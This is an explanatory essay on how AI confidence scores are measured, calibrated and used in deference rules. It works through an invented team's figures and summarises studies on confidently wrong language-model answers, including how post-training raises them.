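# Confidently wrong AI outputs and rules for deferring to AI

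## Confidence, calibration and deference

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is right. To save labour, organisations accept answers at or above a confidence threshold and have people deal with the rest. A deference rule is any such rule for deciding which AI answers a team accepts, which a person reviews and which the team discards. Its main weakness is that it accepts confidently wrong outputs, or confident errors, without human review. These are wrong answers whose confidence is at or above the threshold.

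In an invented example, a team uses a language model to answer 10,000 cases a month. The model gives a percentage chance that each answer is right, and the team accepts answers rated 95% or higher. Each month 6,000 answers meet that threshold, with a mean stated confidence of 98%, and 180 of them are wrong. Of the other 4,000 answers, 1,000 are wrong. Whether the team's rule is sound depends partly on where the percentages come from and how closely they match how often the answers are right.

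### Where the number comes from

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four different quantities, and a supplier who quotes "model confidence" may mean any of them.

One measure of confidence is a probability that the model computes as it answers. A classifier, which picks a label from a fixed list, produces a raw score for every label. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest serves as the confidence. A language model similarly computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text before it. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but that product shrinks as answers get longer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore use the geometric mean. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has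 a probability of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. Many commercial providers don't disclose these internal figures.

Stated confidence is what a model (or a person) reports in words or figures when asked. Kim and Kang, for example, asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". This takes little effort and works with any model. But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication. The number is also not fully repeatable. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two ratings of the same question and answer correlated at 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

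Agreement can be measured without asking the model to assess its own confidence. A user asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and counts the matching answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) defines agreement as the share of samples that give the most common answer, so 40 identical answers out of 50 give an agreement of 0.8. On a test with four options, agreement cannot fall below 0.25 even if the model picks at random, so a low score is hard to compare with a low score on open questions. For free text, a second program also has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

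The remaining candidate is the score of a separate checker, a model that reads the question and the answer and estimates whether the answer is right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained one on the graded past answers of eight language models. They also found that a model has little or no advantage in judging its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. This is a reason to doubt that a model's judgments of its own answers draw on information that other models lack.

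### Why the kinds disagree on one answer

Suppose a user asks for a moon of Jupiter and the model answers "Europa". Io, Ganymede and Callisto would also have been right, so the model's probability is spread over several good answers. Europa might get 0.3, and perhaps three samples in ten would match it. The model's stated confidence and a checker's score could both still be 0.99. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) treats this splitting of probability as a problem in its own right.

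A misconception, by contrast, can make samples agree on a wrong answer, because every sample may repeat it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the same trivia questions, keeping 99 after removing a disputed one. They then drew three more answers to each question. All three matched the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

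Confidence scores also depend on the surrounding text, even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang took five open models' answers to four sets of questions and changed only the text that came before them. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Stated confidence is less sensitive to changes in the text, but it still varies. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded a follow-up request for the chance that each was right, which moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Those percentages are rough because there were only 99 questions. If they held at the invented team's threshold, editing a prompt could shift 400 to 900 cases a month between acceptance and review without changing any answers.

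### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, perfect calibration means that P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. No finite set of answers can confirm this at every value of p. Analysts therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten of them, and compare each group's mean confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

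ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, accₖ the share of that group that is right, and confₖ its mean confidence. With 100 answers in three groups, the calculation might look like this:

| Group | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

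The ECE is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.055. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in the high group and underconfidence in the low group add up instead of cancelling. The ECE also doesn't show how large the gap is in each group. Someone who accepts only high-confidence answers is affected by the 0.07 gap but hardly at all by the 0.10 gap.

The invented team's 6,000 confident answers have a mean confidence of 98%, and 97% of them are right. Most people would call a gap of one percentage point good calibration, but it still means 180 wrong answers a month. Even with perfect calibration at 98% confidence, 2% of the answers would be wrong, or 120 a month.

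Poor calibration can often be fixed. Guo and colleagues found that a newer, larger image classifier was more accurate than an older one but also overconfident. They found that dividing the raw scores by a single well-chosen number was "surprisingly effective" at correcting calibration on most of their datasets. Choosing the number requires cases with known answers that the model did not train on.

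### Ranking

A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the team decide which answers to trust. The model gets 8,820 of its 10,000 answers right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.882, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but no confidence threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. The team also needs ranking, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

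The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The team's figures allow a crude version that uses only whether each answer is above or below the threshold. If each of the 8,820 right answers is paired with each of the 1,180 wrong ones, the right answer is above the threshold and the wrong one below in about 56% of pairs, both are on the same side in 39%, and the order is reversed in 5%. Counting the ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.75.

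AUROC depends only on how confidence scores order the answers, so halving every score would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. Xiao and colleagues compared two confidence measures on Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One was the probability of the word "yes" in reply to a question about correctness, and the other was a stated percentage. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.807 and 0.805, but their ECEs were 0.219 and 0.160. The trained checker that Xiao and colleagues built did better on both metrics, with an AUROC of 0.890 and an ECE of 0.023. Recalibrating the same checker on the answers of another model, Gemma3-27B, cut its ECE from 0.029 to 0.016, but its AUROC stayed at 0.865 because this kind of rescaling cannot correct the order of the answers.

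Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods of estimating confidence on four models and four question sets, and the best method changed with the task. Stated confidence improved when they asked for an answer and a confidence five times and averaged the results. The mean AUROC on open questions rose from 0.72 to 0.81, and the mean ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12. A separate checker can rank answers about as well. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for one across 105,840 sampled answers to only 210 questions. On their trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the exact values deserve little weight.

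Kim and Kang advise reporting both calibration (ECE) and ranking (AUROC), which seems right for a deference rule. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) pointed out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that good ranking is enough if a team sets its threshold by grading a sample of past answers. The team also needs calibration if it takes "95%" to mean that 95% of such answers are correct.

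### Dividing the work

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three basic ways for people and AI to share a task. The AI can advise while a person decides, as when a radiologist consults an image model before reading a scan. A formula can combine their answers. Researchers have used this method to find supernovae, pooling classifications from volunteers and a neural network. Or a routing step can send each case to either the person or the AI. Online platforms do this when a model removes plainly prohibited posts and people judge the ambiguous ones.

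A person who receives advice from an AI has to tell good advice from bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of this arrangement to older research on human advisers, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation and decides what to do with it. The judge can over-rely on the adviser by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely by rejecting correct advice. Combining the person's answer with the AI's removes that decision, but someone still has to answer every case, so it saves little labour.

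Routing saves labour, and in principle it sends each case to whichever party is more likely to be right. But the routing step uses only what is in the file. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may know something that would change the answer, and Nalisnick and colleagues show that no routing rule without access to such knowledge can, in general, match one that has it.

The hypothetical team's rule is a form of routing, since 6,000 cases go to the model alone. For the other 4,000, the team can show reviewers the model's answer as advice or have them judge the cases without it.

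Coverage is the share of cases in which the rule accepts the AI's answer, here 60%. Geifman and El-Yaniv weigh it against the error rate among accepted cases, here 3%. This is one of three rates that people quote for confident errors. If the team accepted everything, coverage would be 100% and the error rate 11.8%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener with the founding analysis of how much coverage a system must give up to reach a target accuracy. For one image classifier that was right about 93.5% of the time, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that accepting 96% of test images gave an error rate of 4.9% among them, and accepting 79% gave 0.9%. How much the error rate falls depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If confidence had no relation to correctness, lower coverage would give people more work and leave the error rate unchanged.

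Coverage can also fall because the model itself abstains, for example by replying that it does not know or that the question has no answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures abstention with two rates, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains and the share of answerable questions on which it abstains anyway. Both are necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. The team's model never abstains, so all 1,180 of its wrong answers reach the deference rule, which holds back 1,000 of them.

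## What counts as a confidently wrong output

The hypothetical team's rule accepts 180 wrong answers a month. How many of these are confident errors depends on the definition, and different definitions suit different decisions. If any error above the confidence threshold counts, the total is 180. Some researchers would count only 60, because the team should expect the other 120 when the mean confidence is 98%.

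### Every error above a threshold

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the older definition. Its example is a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid pages that contain it. If the classifier gets a page wrong with low confidence, the error is a "known unknown", because the firm can tell that the page needs checking. If the classifier gets a page wrong with high confidence, the error is an "unknown unknown", and the firm may never learn of it. Later researchers made "high confidence" precise by setting a threshold and counting every error above it.

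Ordinary quality control tends to miss confident errors. Testers who want to find mistakes without labeling many cases choose the ones where the model is least certain, so they mostly find known unknowns. Random sampling is slow when the important cases are rare. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time, a tester has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier marked as harmless. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to submit pages that would fool the classifier, with a larger bonus for more confident mistakes. For hate speech, 27% of submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages sampled evenly across the confidence range.

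The threshold definition suits a deference rule because the rule already has a threshold. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) observes that people often use a prediction's confidence to judge how much to trust it, and a deference rule formalizes this practice.

Without such a rule, the threshold is a convention that varies between studies. Researchers looking for unknown unknowns in two-label classifiers have typically used 0.65, which few teams would think high enough to skip review. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean confidence of a model's correct answers on the same dataset, so the threshold differs from model to model. The share of errors that count as confident also depends on how confidence is measured. When Xu and colleagues applied several measures to the same trivia answers from the small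 open model Qwen2.5-7B, 21% of its errors were confident as measured by the probability of the generated text, and 78% as measured by one form of stated confidence.

Some researchers judge confidence by a response's wording rather than by a number. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, though only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define it as a confident or plausible error. Such a verbal definition can cover most errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time, on a set that included questions with missing context.

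### Errors beyond what the confidence implies

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to counting every error above a confidence threshold. A calibrated model is wrong 35 times in 100 at a confidence of 0.65, and once in 100 at 0.99, so errors at those rates are consistent with accurate confidence figures. They therefore look for places where a model is wrong more often than its confidence implies.

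Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, express this as a ratio:

ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and the sum covers all checked answers. The sum is the number of errors expected if the confidence is accurate, so a ratio of 1 means errors occurred at the expected rate. For the invented team's accepted answers, the sum is 120 and the actual number of errors is 180, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and an excess of 60 errors.

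Nobody can say which 60 of the 180 are the excess, because the excess is a property of the whole group. The ratio also depends on how the checked answers were chosen. Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected ratio in a sufficiently large random sample is above 1, the model must be overconfident at some level of confidence. They warn that a high ratio among cases picked by a search doesn't prove this, since the search may just be good at finding mistakes. A team that calculated the ratio from customer complaints would have the same problem.

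A team needs the threshold count to decide whether to accept answers without review, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not it was expected from the confidence figures. The team can use the excess count to decide whether to believe those figures. Maurer and Bennette say that users should plan for the expected errors and that an excess can point to remedies such as recalibration.

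The two counts can also rank models differently. If another model gave 6,000 answers at 99.9% confidence and got 18 wrong, the expected number would be 6 and the ratio 3, twice that of the team's model. The team would still prefer 18 errors to 180. If the team's model made exactly 120 errors, the ratio would be 1, with no overall excess to correct. To reduce the 120, the team would have to raise the threshold, review more answers or get a better model.

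### Three rates

Even people who agree on a threshold divide by different totals:

| 180 confident errors as a share of | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| Confident answers | 6,000 | 3% |
| All errors | 1,180 | 15% |

A deference rule needs the 3%. This is the confident error rate, the chance that an answer the team accepts is wrong.

The 1.8% is the confident error rate multiplied by the coverage of 60%. The team can use it to estimate how many complaints to expect, but it can be low simply because the team accepts few answers. If the team accepted only 600 answers and 60 of them were wrong, the rate among all cases would drop to 0.6%, even though 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

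The 15% is the share of the model's errors that the rule accepts, and it depends partly on answers that the team reviews anyway. If the model made 100 errors instead of 1,000 on the 4,000 low-confidence cases, the share would rise from 15% to 64%, even though the accepted answers would be exactly as reliable as before.

A deference rule needs the share of confident answers that are wrong, but published figures often use other denominators. Xu and colleagues, for example, report confident errors as a share of all answers and of all errors. With confidence taken from the probability of the generated text, moving from the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 cut confident errors from 8.3% to 5.8% of all trivia answers but raised them from 20.8% to 23.4% of all errors.

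Sometimes a reader can work out a minimum for the confident error rate, the share of confident answers that are wrong. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes/no factual questions, with a threshold of 0.8 for stated confidence. Confident errors made up 21.1% of all items, and the model answered 63.9% correctly. If every correct answer was confident, the confident error rate was 21.1 / (21.1 + 63.9), or about 25%. If some correct answers fell below the threshold, the rate was higher.

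### What calibration error leaves open

The ECE cannot replace the confident error rate, because it averages over all answers. For example, the following two invented systems both have an ECE of 0.10. System X gives 20% of its answers at 99% confidence, and 49% of those are right. It gives the rest at 70% confidence, and 70% of those are right. System Y gives all its answers at 70% confidence, and 80% of them are right.

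ECE of X = 0.2 × |0.49 − 0.99| + 0.8 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.10

ECE of Y = 1.0 × |0.80 − 0.70| = 0.10

In 10,000 cases, a team using a 95% threshold would accept 2,000 answers from X, of which 1,020 would be wrong, and none from Y. Y's ECE comes entirely from underconfidence.

The ECE does limit how bad the accepted answers can be. If no confidence group straddles the threshold, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy among accepted answers cannot exceed the ECE divided by the coverage. For X the limit is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, which is exactly its gap. But the limit is loose. At the invented team's coverage of 60% and mean confidence of 98%, an ECE of 0.10 would allow anywhere from zero to about 1,120 errors among the 6,000 accepted answers.

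*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical exam questions from the Charité hospital in Berlin, wrongly infers from an ECE of 0.10 that a model makes confidently wrong recommendations "at a rate of at least one in ten decisions". That would be true of a model that gave every answer with high confidence and was overconfident throughout, such as one that was always 100% confident and right 90% of the time. It does not follow from the ECE alone, since Y has the same ECE and makes no confident errors.

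### Whether confident errors are a separate class

Xu and colleagues borrow the word "delusion" from psychiatry for confident errors, which suggests that these errors differ in kind from other mistakes. If they do, evidence about one sort of confident error might apply to the rest, but it might not if they are just the errors whose confidence exceeds some threshold.

Most of the evidence for a difference in kind concerns persistence. Okutomi's study questions the common view that a confident error is fragile, so that a small change in the input would tip the model into another answer. The argument starts from a simple mathematical system whose state z changes at each step:

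zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + b + noise

If the matrix A shrinks disturbances over time, the state settles near a fixed point, z* = (I − A)⁻¹ b. The equation doesn't guarantee that this point is the right answer, so a system can be stable but wrong, which Okutomi calls stable miscalibration.

To test whether confident errors are fragile in language models, Okutomi took 80 questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered confidently, 40 correctly and 40 wrongly. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters processed the questions with slight random noise added to the numerical form of the text. If confident errors were fragile, the noise should have moved the models' internal states further on the questions answered wrongly, but it did not clearly do so in any of the three. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average movement was 17.1 for those questions and 16.8 for the others, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.65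 to 1.28.

The result counts against fragility as a general explanation for confident errors, but it is weak evidence that they persist. The main limitation is that the noise test measured movement inside the models, not whether their answers changed. GPT-4.1 mini's answers determined how the questions were grouped, but the three open models may have erred on different questions. Okutomi also curated the questions and labels without independent annotators, and with 40 questions per group, the study could easily miss a modest difference.

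In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote questions about an invented trading desk and an invented restaurant group, where some familiar words have special meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. Neither agreement between samples nor stated confidence predicted errors well. On a subset of 456 questions, both separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.62. For familiar words with new meanings, the figures were 0.56 and 0.46, close to chance.

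*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether confident errors are just noise. The researchers studied questions that a model could answer when asked directly but got wrong after some harmless introductory text. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The researchers then changed the introductory text and compared the two sets of confident errors. On one dataset, the sets overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors therefore recurred more than chance would explain, although most changed with the text. The models were mainly small, and the researchers induced the errors on purpose.

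Kim and Gal's group tested whether wrong answers persist when a question is reworded. For two small open models, 36% of wrong answers stayed wrong in every variation the researchers tried, and 62% became right in at least one. The 36% is an upper limit, because another wording might still produce a right answer. The result also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know", only 4% of errors stayed wrong in every variation without the model ever admitting uncertainty.

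Confident errors persist partly because of how researchers select them. Xu and colleagues found that models asked to reconsider were more likely to stand by confident errors than by other errors. This is roughly what one would expect, because asking a model to reconsider is close to asking for its confidence again. Outside information had a more even effect. When Xu and colleagues supplied relevant passages, Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors fell by 65% and its other errors by 68%.

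Bennette and colleagues recalibrated their image classifiers before searching for errors, to test whether confident errors are only the tail of ordinary miscalibration. They still found more errors than the classifiers' confidence implied, so a simple error of scale can't explain the result. But confidence may have been right on average and too high for certain kinds of image, which would be local miscalibration. The hate speech results fit this explanation. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on the pages that the old one had misclassified, and it learned to classify them well, so the errors had patterns in common.

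Hard questions are another possible explanation. Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. They conclude that the same questions are difficult for both models. Difficulty explains why a model is wrong, but not why it is confident. Missing information can explain both, because a passage may give no hint that it uses a familiar word in a special sense. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model that reports its own confidence. Its AUROC on the invented vocabularies rose from 0.64 without definitions to 0.82 with short explanations based on the source. The explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so better confidence may be only part of the reason for the rise.

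Faulty labels distort the measured error rate most where a model is most reliable. If the invented team's answer key wrongly rejected 1% of right answers, it would add about 58 false errors to the 180 real ones among the accepted answers, and 30 false errors to the 1,000 real ones among the other 4,000 answers. Real answer keys can be much worse. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each of their four sources against the original text. Both models supported the key on 18 of the 20 questions about the invented vocabularies and 13 about commercial contracts, but on only 3 about Reddit communities and 5 about a cryptocurrency exchange. Wu and Xiao treat the last two sets as exploratory because the source texts often allow more than one answer.

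One reply to the sceptic is to define confidently wrong outputs by their effect on a deference rule. An error above the confidence threshold goes out without review, whether it comes from a misconception, a missing definition or the 2% error rate expected when 98% confidence is accurate. Maurer and Bennette similarly call such mistakes damaging because users take the fewest precautions with high-confidence predictions. This lack of scrutiny is a good enough reason to count confident errors separately.

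Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that these errors are alike in any other way. If the team raised its threshold from 95% to 99%, some of the 180 would go to reviewers and stop being confident errors, even though the model and its answers had not changed. Errors grouped by a threshold need not share a cause or remedy, and a check that catches misconceptions may do nothing about missing definitions. The reply also does not help with faulty labels, because a right answer that the key marks wrong is not an error at any threshold.

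## How often language models are wrong when confident

The invented team's rule accepts 180 wrong answers among 6,000, a confident error rate of 3%. A real team would have to grade a sample of accepted answers to estimate its own rate, and could not safely use a published rate instead. In one set of tests on factual questions, all with a threshold of 0.95, the rate ranged from under 3% to over 25%, depending mostly on how developers had trained the model.

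### Counting confident errors

A team needs past cases for which it has the right answers. It splits them at random into two halves, sets the threshold on the first half and counts confident errors on the second. Using the same cases for both would make the rule look better than it is. If someone tries twenty thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, the low count comes partly from a good threshold and partly from luck that won't carry over to new cases.

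An expert then rechecks every apparent confident error, since some will be correct answers that don't match the answer key. For *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked 500 confident errors drawn at random from five models' answers to factual questions, without knowing which model had given each answer. They confirmed 493 as genuine errors. Of the other seven answers, three differed from the key only in their level of detail, such as Woodstock instead of Blenheim Palace for Winston Churchill's birthplace. Two used a name missing from the key, and the software had extracted the other two badly. Keys for looser questions can be much worse, as Wu and Xiao found with their key for questions about Reddit communities.

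Rechecking only the apparent errors can lower the error count but not raise it, so the expert should also check a random sample of the confident answers that the answer key marks right. If 1% of the team's 5,820 such answers were wrong, the count of confident errors would rise by 58, or about a third.

Small samples can hide a high error rate. If a share p of confident answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

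(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Confident answers graded, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only confident answers count towards n, so at the team's coverage of 60%, the second half of the test would need 5,000 cases to contain 3,000 confident answers. The two halves together would take 10,000 cases, a month's work. A team that has already fixed its threshold can save effort by grading only answers above it.

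The team will usually find some errors. If it graded 300 confident answers and found nine wrong, it would estimate an error rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%, or about 84 to 336 confident errors a month.

The team should also report the error rate by subject, because the average can hide a high rate in one subject. If 120 of the 180 errors were among 600 answers on one subject, 20% of those answers would be wrong, compared with 1.1% elsewhere. The sample sizes in the table apply to each subject separately. Spreading 300 graded answers over 20 subjects leaves 15 for each, and finding no errors in 15 answers is compatible with an error rate as high as 18%.

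### What post-training does to confidence

A base model is a language model trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, and 9,758 came from the trivia collection TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.95.

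The researchers report confident errors as a share of all questions. Their counts also give the confident error rate:

| Model | Confident errors, % of questions (base → post-trained) | Confident error rate (base → post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.4 → 6.1 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 → 7.9 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.2 → 2.7 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.3 → 2.5 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
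| Qwen3-14B | 0.5 → 9.3 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

The base version of Qwen3-8B gave 1,935 answers above the confidence threshold, of which 50 were wrong, a confident error rate of 2.6%. The post-trained version gave 6,908, of which 1,768 were wrong, a rate of 25.6%. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors grew 35-fold. The rate grew only tenfold, because post-training put about 3.6 times as many answers above the threshold.

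These are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and they answered without looking anything up. The study measured confidence using token probabilities, whereas the invented team uses stated confidence. The results give the team a reason to measure its own rate again whenever the supplier retrains the model.

#### Chat format or changed weights

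Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. To find out whether the format caused the extra confidence, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models a bare question-and-answer prompt. The number of confident errors fell but stayed well above the base models' level:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, bare prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
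|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The researchers conclude that most of the increase comes from changes in the weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. This fairly describes Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B if the effects multiply. For Mistral-7B, the new weights raise the count 14-fold and the chat format then roughly doubles it. But if the effects add, the conclusion looks doubtful. The new weights and the chat format together added errors, and 51% of those errors remained for Mistral-7B when a bare prompt replaced the chat format, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the bare prompt had none. People who use a finished chat product get both effects.

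The paper gives two conflicting sets of confident error counts for Qwen3-8B and does not explain why. Post-training increased the count from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison, but from 92 to 924 elsewhere. A breakdown that matches the smaller increase implies confident error rates of 1.3% before post-training and 8.1% after. Post-training raised accuracy in that breakdown but lowered it in the main comparison, so the test conditions probably differed. Both versions show a large rise in confident errors, but the exact figure for any one model deserves little weight.

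#### Which stage does it

Tülu 3, a model based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, has a published version from each stage of its post-training. The base model made 63 confident errors on the 22,267 questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, raised the number to 258. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better, raised it to 621. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check raised it to 852. Across these four versions, the confident error rate rose from about 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%.

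A similar series based on Mistral-7B shows that token probabilities can mislead when the models being compared answer in different styles. After supervised fine-tuning, confident errors at a threshold of 0.95 fell from 186 to 13 because the model had started answering in full sentences, and ordinary variation in the small words lowered its mean probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341.

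Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the mathematics of DPO. Let Δ be how much further training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is a positive constant. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ. A wider gap therefore always lowers the loss, even on a question whose answer the model never learned. Because training stops after a limited number of steps, the formula shows a direction of pressure but not how large the effect will be.

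Their remedy caps βΔ, with a lower cap where the original model was unsure. After one pass through the training data, the cap made almost no difference to a post-trained Mistral-7B, which made 1,591 confident errors with it and 1,630 without. After eight passes, the model made 1,559 confident errors with the cap, 35% fewer than the 2,409 it made without. Accuracy was 47.6% with the cap and 43.8% without. The model had made 1,615 confident errors before any of this extra training, so the cap mostly kept prolonged training from adding errors and removed few of the existing ones.

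#### What happens when the model answers again

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models would repeat their confident errors when asked again. They took 1,000 of these errors from post-trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and drew ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The same wrong answer persisted in 68% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72% for Qwen3-8B, and the right answer appeared in only 7% and 6%. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes answers more random, persistence fell to 44% and 50%, but the right answer still appeared in only 12% and 11%. Agreement among samples was therefore almost useless for separating right from wrong confident answers, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

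Discarding the least confident fifth of the answers with confidence above 0.95 reduced the error rate from 25% to 22% for Mistral-7B and from 26% to 21% for Qwen3-8B.

Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed 75% of its confident errors but also 35% of its right confident answers. The researchers count that as a failure because they require a method to keep 97% of right answers, and no method that did so removed more than 8.3% of confident errors. A team with reviewers might judge differently. If the prompt had the same effect on Qwen3-8B's answers in the main comparison, it would cut the share of confident answers that were wrong from 26% to about 12%. It would also cut the number of confident answers by 45%, and reviewers would handle the questions the model no longer answered confidently.

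### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence, the kind the invented team uses. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

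That nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The same model can be overconfident on one set and underconfident on another:

| Question set | Claude Sonnet 4: confidence / accuracy | GPT-o3: confidence / accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 83% / 99% | 76% / 98% | 93% / 99% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 92% / 97% | 83% / 98% | 95% / 98% |
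| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% / 84% | 83% / 86% | 99% / 85% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 71% / 45% | 82% / 97% | 98% / 97% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident on the sets it found easy and overconfident on those it found hard. The logic puzzles were hard for that model and easy for the other two, so a team can't judge difficulty from the questions alone. (There were only 86 puzzles, which makes small differences on them unreliable.)

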